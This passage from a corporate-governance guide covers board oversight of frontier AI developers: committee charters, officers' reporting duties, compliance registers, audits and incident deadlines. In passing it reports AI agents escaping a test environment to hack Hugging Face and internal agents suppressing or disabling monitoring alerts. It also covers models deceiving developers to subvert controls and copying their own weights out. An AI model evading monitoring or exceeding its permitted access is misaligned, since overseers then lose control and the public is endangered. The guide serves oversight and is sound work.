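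The Code goes further than the Delaware cases in separating the executive who monitors risk from those who build and sell models. Under the presumption, a chief scientist who directs model training can own the risk but cannot also be the independent monitor. This separation makes sense because an executive with a release date to meet has a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably.

Complying with the Code does not guarantee that directors have met their duties under Delaware law, however. The Code allows an audit committee to do the oversight, but having one did not protect Boeing's directors in 2021.

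Commitment 8 also requires signatories to have their management bodies oversee the resources for this work, including people, money, information and computing power. A board could meet this by comparing the computing power the safety team requested with what it received. The commitment also calls for a healthy risk culture, with examples such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actually use. These examples are optional, but a committee can ask for the survey results.

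In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to have a board committee when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

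The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no common auditor or testing method, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 each company agreed with administration officials to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. Each company will also aim to have its committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

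Breaking this promise would not in itself be illegal, so a stockholder could not cite a missed date as the legal violation that usually supports a Caremark claim. It would still be awkward for directors, because it would show that the company had publicly recognised the need for board oversight and then failed to provide it. A company that claimed to have a working committee when it did not could also violate the state bans on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

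### Safety committee, audit committee or full board

A dedicated safety committee can give the subject the most time. Boeing's met about every six weeks, which would be hard for a committee that also reviews the accounts each quarter. The board can recruit members for it who understand model evaluation or computer security. The main danger is that the other directors leave safety to the committee and stop asking about it. SolarWinds' committees, for instance, did not report to the full board on cybersecurity.

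An existing audit committee has a firmer guarantee of independence than a safety committee. American securities rules generally require every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, even if one stockholder controls the company, but set no such rule for safety committees. Audit committee members are also used to questioning auditors and handling complaints from staff. But boards usually choose them for their financial knowledge, and the fixed deadlines for accounts can easily push model safety off the agenda. A separate risk committee has more time for model safety, though if it also covers currency, supply and reputation, it may treat catastrophic risk as just one of many risks.

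If the full board handles frontier AI matters itself, directors don't have to rely on a committee to pass on what it learns. That can work at a company with five or six directors, where a committee would include half of them anyway. But the full board has the least time for the subject, and some of its members may be executives who run the work under review. A safety researcher may not speak freely about a rushed test with the chief executive in the room. A board that does this should hold part of every safety discussion without executives.

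For most covered developers, a dedicated committee is the best choice because the work is technical and frequent, and the Code and the accord both call for a committee or something close to it. A very small board can reasonably do without one, and a company with a strong risk committee can give it the work if the company changes that committee's charter and adds meeting time.

Directors who are not on a committee keep their oversight duty after they delegate work to it. Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's reports on matters assigned to it, if they reasonably believe the committee merits their confidence. They need reports to rely on, so the committee should send a written one to every regular board meeting. Every director should also have access to the committee's papers, except those about that director's own conduct.

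### What the committee's charter should contain

The charter turns these choices into rules that survive a change of chairman or chief executive. It should cover the following:

1. Subject. The charter names catastrophic risk, compliance with the frontier AI laws and compliance with the safety framework.
2. Companies covered. It extends to every entity in the group that trains, tests or deploys frontier models.
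3. Membership. The committee has at least three directors, none of them an executive, and at least one can question technical evidence without help from management.
4. Reports. Managers must deliver a fixed list of reports, whatever the results, and must give immediate notice of listed events. The board's calendar sets the meeting dates.
5. Access to people and records. The committee can question any employee and obtain any record without management's consent.
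6. Outside experts. It can hire its own technical advisers, auditors and lawyers, and the company pays them.
7. Protection for the head of safety. The chief executive needs the committee's consent to dismiss this officer or reduce the officer's pay or authority.
8. Releases. The charter says whether the committee can delay a model or only give advice, and who can overrule it.
9. Reports to the full board. The committee reports in writing to every regular meeting and immediately passes on serious matters.
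10. Annual review. The committee checks whether it carried out each of its duties during the year.

The rights of access matter most when executives would prefer that directors not hear something. A clause could read:

> The Committee may speak with any employee, contractor or adviser of the Company and obtain any record, without the consent or presence of any officer. It may retain experts and counsel of its choice at the Company's expense. No one may be penalized for answering the Committee truthfully.

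The charter can give the committee a right to information but no right to instruct staff. Requests can go through the committee's chair, who keeps a list of them so that five directors do not separately ask one team for the same test results. These limits address an objection executives may raise, that the arrangement lets directors interrupt engineers and run the laboratory.

The committee's power over releases is harder to settle. A reasonable compromise is to let it delay a release or an extensive internal use until the full board meets. The charter would require that meeting within a few days. If the committee could only give advice, the company might release the model before the full board met. But a permanent veto would let two or three directors decide a major commercial question against the wishes of the rest.

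The charter should not include duties that the committee is unlikely to perform. If it requires the committee to review every evaluation and the minutes show only three reviews in a year, a stockholder can cite the discrepancy.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic arrange oversight

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which is separate from the board of OpenAI Group. A memorandum of understanding that OpenAI reached with California's attorney general in October 2025 partly connects the two boards. It gives the committee's chair, then Zico Kolter, the right to observe OpenAI Group board meetings, although he was not to be a director of that company.

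An observer can tell the Group's directors about a warning but cannot vote on their response. OpenAI should therefore send the committee's written reports to the Group board. The accord calls for an independent committee of the company's board, but OpenAI has two boards. OpenAI could form a committee of the Group board, or have that board formally adopt the Foundation committee's work and receive its reports. The Foundation committee's minutes and the papers it receives are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much of its work already reaches the Group's directors.

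Anthropic's board had seven seats before the company's planned stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026). Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four, though one of its seats was vacant. The chief executive could break tied votes, so if directors split evenly on a safety question, the head of management could have decided a matter on which they were supposed to oversee him.

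Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a structure for the listing in which the trust generally has authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust does not manage the company's daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It influences the company through the directors it chooses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Either way, briefing the trustees cannot replace a report to the board.

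Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Both hold seats that the trust fills, and neither is an Anthropic executive, which fits the accord's call for independence. But with only two members, one absence or conflict of interest leaves a single director to do the committee's work. The trust's control over the board exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq governance rules. The company is using that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating and governance committee, so the safety committee's independence does not mean that the board's other committees are independent.

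Anthropic's safety policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, this officer approved certain training and deployment decisions and had to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. If the science job included running research, an executive with both jobs could not be the independent monitor under the Code's presumption, and another executive would have to be the monitor.

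In early October, loops noted that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public. Anthropic also does not publish the minutes of its safety and risk committee, which would show what the committee receives and how it responds.

### The officers' own duty to report upward

The general counsel and the head of safety have a personal reason to make the system work, because officers owe the oversight duty too. The McDonald's ruling confirmed this in January 2023, after stockholders sued the company's former chief people officer, David Fairhurst, over sexual misconduct at the company, including allegations about his own behaviour. As Stanford Law School explains, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems and to report red flags to the board. The court added that an especially serious warning might require an officer to speak up even about another executive's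 area.

A breach still requires bad faith, so an officer does not breach the duty merely by misjudging a test result. Plaintiffs must also meet the usual requirements for a derivative suit. But Delaware does not let a company's charter protect officers from damages in such a suit.

One red flag for technical executives, according to Stanford Law School, is an internal report that a system has begun changing itself in ways that erase its logs, or that safety measurements have moved outside documented limits. An officer who receives such a report and tells neither the risk committee nor the audit committee may face personal liability.

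Job descriptions should say when these officers must speak and to whom. The general counsel's should require the officer to:

- brief the board every year, and after any change in the law, on what each frontier AI law requires and which companies in the group it covers;
- keep the table of duties up to date and collect the quarterly confirmations from other officers;
- tell the chief executive and the committee's chair, at the same time, about credible evidence that the company has broken one of these laws or its safety framework;
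- tell the committee if anyone tries to withhold a report from directors or make its findings sound milder.

The head of safety's should require the officer to:

- report every quarter on compliance with the framework, using the same measurements each time;
- notify the chief executive and the committee's chair within 24 hours if a model reaches a risk threshold without the safeguards that the framework requires;
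- give the same notice if another executive overrules a safety recommendation, or if the team loses the logs or monitoring it needs to judge a serious risk;
- meet the committee every quarter without other executives present.

The officer tells the chief executive and the committee's chair at the same time because, if the chief executive controlled when directors found out, the system would fail in cases where the chief executive caused the problem or wanted to delay the answer. A chief executive who expects to hear bad news first may see this as disloyal, but the rule also protects the officer from having to decide under pressure whether to go over the chief executive's head.

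The notice about overruled recommendations addresses a common reason that warnings fail to reach the board. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the newspaper, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. The account does not establish what the directors knew. Under the rule proposed here, a decision to reject a formal safety recommendation would have reached the committee's chair within a day, even if the executives believed they were right.

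Officers who fear personal liability may send directors everything. The listed triggers should limit this. For example, a routine test failure that the team has fixed can wait for the quarterly report. An officer who cannot tell whether an event meets a trigger can settle it with a short call to the committee's chair, and should keep a note of the answer.

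## Reporting on the safety framework: revisions, compliance and audits

Under California's SB 53, a covered developer faces penalties if it breaks its own safety framework. Directors who have only read the framework know what the company promised but have no evidence that staff are keeping those promises, just as Blue Bell's sanitation manual was not evidence that its staff followed it.

The law leaves most of the safety framework's content to the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, considers this a low bar because a developer can adopt almost any safety plan and change it when it needs to, as long as it follows the current version and describes it honestly. A company with that freedom has little excuse for breaching a plan it wrote itself.

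### Turning promises into a compliance register

In California and Illinois, a framework must describe the developer's approach to the same ten subjects. To check compliance, the general counsel and the head of safety should list every promise in the framework on its own line in a register. Each line should name an officer responsible for the promise and cite evidence that someone outside that officer's team could examine. The table lists the ten subjects, with a typical promise for each.

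| Subject | Typical promise | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards and best practices | Compare the framework with named standards each year | General counsel | Dated comparison, with gaps marked |
| 2. Capability thresholds | Test each new model against every threshold | Head of safety | Results, and the version tested |
| 3. Mitigations | Release no model above a threshold without listed safeguards | Head of safety | Results of attempts to defeat the safeguards |
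| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | A named group reviews the assessments before the decision | Head of safety | Signed decision, with any dissent |
| 5. Third-party assessment | Outside evaluators test models near a threshold | Head of safety | The evaluators' own report and the limits on their access |
| 6. Updates | Reconsider the framework after listed events | General counsel | Log of those events and what followed |
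| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Only approved staff can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Head of security | Access records and results of simulated break-ins |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Investigate every alert within a fixed time | Head of research or product | Response times and results of drills |
| 9. Internal governance | Officers and committees carry out their assigned reviews | General counsel | Minutes and signed confirmations |
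| 10. Internal use | Monitor the company's own use for attempts to get around oversight | Head of safety | Share of use monitored and number of unresolved alerts |

The register then needs two more columns, for status and exceptions. Three lines from an imaginary developer's register for the second quarter might read:

| Promise | Owner | Evidence | Status | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each new model for cyber capability before release | Head of safety | Results of 3 June for the release version | Met | None |
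| Review internal monitoring alerts within 24 hours | Head of safety | Alert log, April to June | Not met | 41 of 1,900 alerts reviewed late; two more reviewers start on 1 August |
| Only approved staff can copy unreleased weights | Head of security | No access check since February | Unknown | Check due on 15 July |

Officers must be able to mark a promise "unknown". If they can choose only between "met" and "not met", most will enter "met" for a promise that nobody has checked. Internal audit should also test a few of the promises marked "met" every quarter, without announcing in advance which ones.

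Exceptions need care because managers cannot excuse the company from a legal duty. If the framework allows the chief executive to postpone a test in an emergency, a postponement on those terms complies with the framework. Without such a clause, the postponement is a departure from the framework, whoever approved it, and the company should record it as one in the register.

Some promises, such as applying "appropriate" safeguards, are too vague for the head of safety to test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary from April 2025, argued that the framework's sections on safeguards committed the company to little because they set no level of assurance. Companies have an incentive to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. Directors should still prefer a shorter framework with testable promises, because vague wording leaves the company arguing about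 its own text after a release, as happened to OpenAI in 2026.

The committee does not need the whole register every quarter. It needs every line marked "not met" or "unknown", every line whose status has changed, and internal audit's test results. It should hear immediately about a serious departure, which the company can define as any of the following:

- a release, or extensive internal use, without an assessment or safeguard that the framework requires;
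- a departure that weakens protection for a model at or above a risk threshold;
- a departure that continues after the responsible officer learns of it;
- a departure that makes a published statement untrue.

### What directors should see before a model is used

Managers should give the committee a written report before it reviews a model that has reached a new risk threshold. Extensive internal use also triggers this review. The state laws don't define that term, so the framework should. One workable definition covers any model that can change the company's code or training systems without a person approving each step.

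Internal use of a model deserves at least as much attention as its release. The developer publishes a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and staff may have used the model for months by then. Apart from the confidential summaries sent to the state, the committee's paper may be the only account of the risk from internal use that anyone outside management reads.

The paper should contain:

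1. the version the company tested and the version it intends to use or release;
2. the results against each threshold, with the known weaknesses of the tests;
3. each safeguard that the framework requires at that level, and the evidence that it works;
4. the findings of outside evaluators in their own words, with the time and access they had;
5. any requirement whose meaning is in dispute, and any objection from staff;
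6. the draft transparency report;
7. the findings that would lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a new coding model on 5 February, shows why a one-line conclusion is not enough. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many different requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. In a second exercise of 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which an automated monitor let through material it should have blocked. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, given up to 200 tries at each.

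OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks from the first exercise were no reason to hold back the release, because it planned to fix the gaps and had other safeguards, including action against the accounts of suspicious users. A committee could reasonably accept that argument, but it would need the numbers to judge it. The committee might also ask whether anyone had repeated the tests on the final model, because the testers in both exercises had worked with earlier ones. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly.

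### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same release led to an early public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities at levels such as High and Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High in any category until it has put safeguards in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

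Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project's allegation concerned safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that the model's High cyber rating made these safeguards compulsory and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. It did not claim that OpenAI had released the model without any safeguards.

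OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework requires those safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

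Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The April 2025 commentary gives his reading some support, since it identified cybersecurity well before the dispute as the only category that triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks alone.

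OpenAI's system card makes its position harder to defend on either reading of the framework. One reading requires the safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked after the event and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The other makes the duty depend on autonomy, for which OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust test. This does not prove a violation, because OpenAI may have been right about both the meaning of its text and the model's limits. But it was relying on a disputed reading and on its assessment of a capability it could not measure well.

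California has announced no finding on the allegation. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different event, the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

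SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but none for failing to follow a framework. A reasonable misreading might reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity, but it is not a defence under the statute. Before a release, the general counsel should therefore put in writing how the company interprets any disputed requirement, and the committee should see that opinion along with the strongest case against it. If the company wants to rely on a narrower meaning, it should amend the framework first. OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the system card, published the day it released the model, and promised clearer wording in a later version.

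### Revising the framework

Neither California nor Illinois requires a regulator's approval for a revision, and neither law forbids a developer to weaken its safeguards. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. Directors are therefore the main check on a revision before it takes effect. Their review should follow these steps:

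1. Trigger. The general counsel records what prompted the revision, such as an incident, an audit finding, a new law or a newly discovered ambiguity. The record also lists any model whose release depends on the change.
2. Comparison. Directors receive the old and new text side by side, including every deletion. A summary of the changes is no substitute, because its author decides what counts as a change.
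3. Effect on safeguards. For each change, the head of safety states whether any current or planned model could now go ahead with less testing, weaker protection or less review. Replacing "will" with "aims to" counts as weakening.
4. Approval. The safety committee makes a recommendation and the full board votes. The minutes record the reasons and any dissent.
5. Publication. The general counsel publishes the new version with its justification.

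The laws do not define a material change. The safe course is to treat any change as material if it weakens a safeguard, alters a threshold or changes who makes a decision. To OpenAI, for example, adding an autonomy condition in its promised clarification would only make its original meaning clearer, but a reader who shared the Midas Project's interpretation would see it as removing a safeguard and would expect a justification.

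The 30-day period also creates a legal risk if the company relies on a revision before publishing it. Suppose the board weakens a testing rule on 1 March, the company releases a model under the new rule on 10 March, and it publishes the revision on 25 March. The publication is on time, but the published framework still required the old test on 10 March, so the attorney general could argue that the company broke its own framework. The company can avoid this by publishing the revision before anyone relies on it.

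The published justification should give the same reasons as the board paper. If directors approved a change mainly because a competitor was about to release a similar model, but the company publicly cites only advances in testing, the justification could be misleading.

#### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models.

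Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping unilaterally would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. One could also object that the new condition removes the pause when rivals are close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

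Kaplan's argument is persuasive, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes the lead. But a board that accepts it should record that the change weakens a safeguard and ask what it gets in return. The company can enter a roadmap's dated goals in the compliance register immediately, but before adding "a significant lead" it must decide how to measure it and who makes the judgement.

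The rewritten policy may not be the document the law requires the company to follow. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a change to the policy does not automatically change the statutory framework. However, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so an inaccurate claim about a voluntary policy can still break the law. A board whose company has two such documents should ask for a list of the differences between them.

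#### The annual review

If the yearly review that the state laws require leads to no changes in the framework, the board should still receive a dated record of what the reviewers considered and why they made none.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can use the same review to satisfy the Code and the state laws if they follow the Code's stricter rules. They must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it has become materially inadequate or that they are materially failing to follow it. The assessment covers both the text and whether the company has followed it, so the year's register is a natural place to start. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The AI Office must receive the updated text within five business days.

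### Checking public statements against internal evidence

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk extends to how a developer manages that risk. A covered developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. Neither rule prohibits a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

To rely on that exception, a company needs to show what it knew when it made the statement. The general counsel should keep a list of the company's main safety claims, including those in system cards, the website, investor documents, testimony, sales material and executives' social media posts. Each entry should give the evidence for the claim, the officer who checked it and the date. For example, a claim that the company tests every model before release should link to the matching line in the compliance register.

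Short statements tend to leave out qualifications. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Fortune quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, and treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Altman's version erred towards overstating the danger, so it probably did no harm. But it would be serious if a company shortened "our tests found no evidence of this ability" to "the model cannot do this".

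A statement can also become untrue after the company has published it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive and contrasts them with the company's later disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responds that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has decided the dispute.

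Disclosing a failure later does not correct an earlier claim that is still on the website. When a line in the register changes to "not met", the general counsel should check within days which public statements depend on it, and correct them. The committee should hear about any material correction. Once a year, it should also ask to see the evidence for the ten or so most important claims.

The company should expect regulators to ask for the same evidence. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks, and that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. SB 53's good-faith exception would not protect a company against claims under other laws, because SB 53's duties apply in addition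 to those laws.

### The Illinois audit

Management prepares the register, the release papers and the list of claims, so directors need an independent check on them. The yearly Illinois audit will provide one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a covered developer, whichever is later. The Illinois Act sets no date for the first report, so the committee should put a delivery date in the contract.

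Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Few firms are likely to meet both requirements, and many technical evaluators already work for the developers. The Act does not say whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer has a financial interest in it. The committee should ask every candidate for a list of its other work for the company and exclude any firm that helped write the framework.

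The company must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read files on its premises and restricting notes. These rules protect secrets such as model weights, but they could make a thorough audit impossible. At its private meeting with the committee, the auditor should say whether any restriction, delay or missing record limited the work.

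The report must contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, the auditor's view of whether the company has substantially complied, a description of each material deviation with its explanation, and any recommendations. Readers can judge the audit itself from the rest of the report, which lists the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest, and the methods and information they used, and includes the lead auditor's signature.

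The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and the audit itself. Incident reporting and the employee channel are in other sections. The company can also pay the auditor to examine them, and probably should, since a framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents.

#### Who receives the report

The Act does not require anyone to give the report to the directors. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The company may redact trade secrets, material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that federal or state law requires it to remove. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.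 Directors who read only the published copy could miss the most serious findings.

The auditor should send the unredacted report to the committee's chair, the head of internal audit and management at the same time. If management receives it first, it may press the auditor to soften the findings before directors see them. Management should still have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should give the committee a list of the changes it makes. Once the report is sent, every director should have the same access to it as to the committee's other papers, subject to the security rules that bind the auditor.

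A board that meets every quarter may not meet within the thirty days, so the committee should schedule a meeting for the second week after the company receives the audit report, to hear from the auditor and review the proposed redactions. An officer whose work the auditor criticises should not decide what to redact. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

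The head of internal audit should track the recommendations, giving each one an owner, a deadline and a test for whether the work is complete. The owner can propose closing an item, but only internal audit can close it. The committee receives the list every quarter, with overdue items first. Management may have good reason to reject a recommendation, for instance if it would weaken security, and the committee should then decide whether to reject it and record its reasons. If an auditor reports the same legal breach two years running and the minutes show no response, a stockholder would have strong evidence for a claim under the second prong.

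A developer can find out before 2028 whether it would pass an Illinois audit. California's framework duty already applies, so the internal audit team can run a practice audit in 2027 using the Illinois requirements. Companies that signed the White House accord also promised to hire an external auditor, and they could use that auditor's first year to find missing records before Illinois requires them to publish the result.

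### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate auditors but do not require any developer to have an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, saying that the industry cannot "grade its own homework". For now, a developer in California may still assess itself unless it chooses an audit or another law requires one.

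AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 appears to fit that definition. A company that hires one firm to examine its framework under both Illinois and California law should therefore make sure the firm will be registered.

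The independence rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in Illinois. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A committee could adopt these rules for its Illinois auditor from the start, which would settle most of the doubts the Illinois wording leaves about consulting fees and former employees.

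SB 813 sets up a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under one of the two laws, an audit may also help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI. Directors should ask counsel how much protection an audit would provide before relying on it, and should not assume that it would affect a claim under Delaware law.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, while OpenAI supported them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the Alliance's objection that California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing, which could add to the differences between jurisdictions. The objection has some merit for a developer that must satisfy Illinois, California and the European Union. A single audit plan that applies the strictest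 rule on each point would limit duplication, but it could not prevent later standards from conflicting.

The dates may also change. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. The general counsel should confirm the current registration date before the committee signs an audit contract that runs beyond 2027. The contract should let the company replace a firm that fails to register.

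## Reporting on incidents: escalation, filing deadlines and decisions not to file

Quarterly board reports come too late for an incident. From 1 January 2027, a covered developer may have only 72 hours to report one to New York and Illinois, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in danger. Managers will make these reports, but directors need to hear of the incident early enough to question the response. Directors also need to know about events that the company decided not to report, because the legal definitions leave out much that should worry a board.

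### What counts as a reportable incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It can be any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
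- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Because of the injury condition, none of the three states would require an incident report on the theft of a company's most dangerous model's weights until the theft had hurt someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk probably has to be as large as the definition of "catastrophic risk" specifies before it must be reported, so a cyberattack by a model could cost its victims $200 million without hurting anyone and still not require a report.

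Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can count even if nobody was harmed, and it is the hardest to judge. Staff must decide whether a false statement was deception or an ordinary error, and whether it shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Competent people could easily disagree about both.

Employees may also use the term "critical safety incident" more broadly than the company's lawyers do. The definition in the whistleblower part of SB 53 includes access to model weights that damages property, and extends to general-purpose models below the frontier threshold. A covered employee can therefore be right to call something a critical safety incident even when the company has no duty to report it.

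The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". It covers the death of even one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

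### The deadlines

| Regime | What starts the period | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois | Learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
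| All three states | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The New York text has two triggers joined by "or", so a company might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. That argument isn't available in Illinois, where the only trigger is a reasonable belief. A company should apply the Illinois test in both states. It should also count California's 15 days from when it forms a reasonable belief, since SB 53 doesn't define "discovering".

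A company can form a reasonable belief before anyone writes down a conclusion. If an engineer saw the decisive evidence on Thursday and a committee of managers agreed on what it meant on Friday, a regulator could count the filing period from Thursday. The company should record when each important fact reached a responsible employee, and file some hours before the deadline it calculates.

The 24-hour duty has its own starting point, which could be days after the incident if investigators only then realise that someone might die. The alert goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, and the company should still file the ordinary report.

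Each state may also designate a federal reporting rule for developers to follow instead of its own, so the general counsel should check for a designation before relying on these periods.

The European deadlines depend on the harm. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory sends the AI Office an initial report within these periods, save in exceptional circumstances:

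| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

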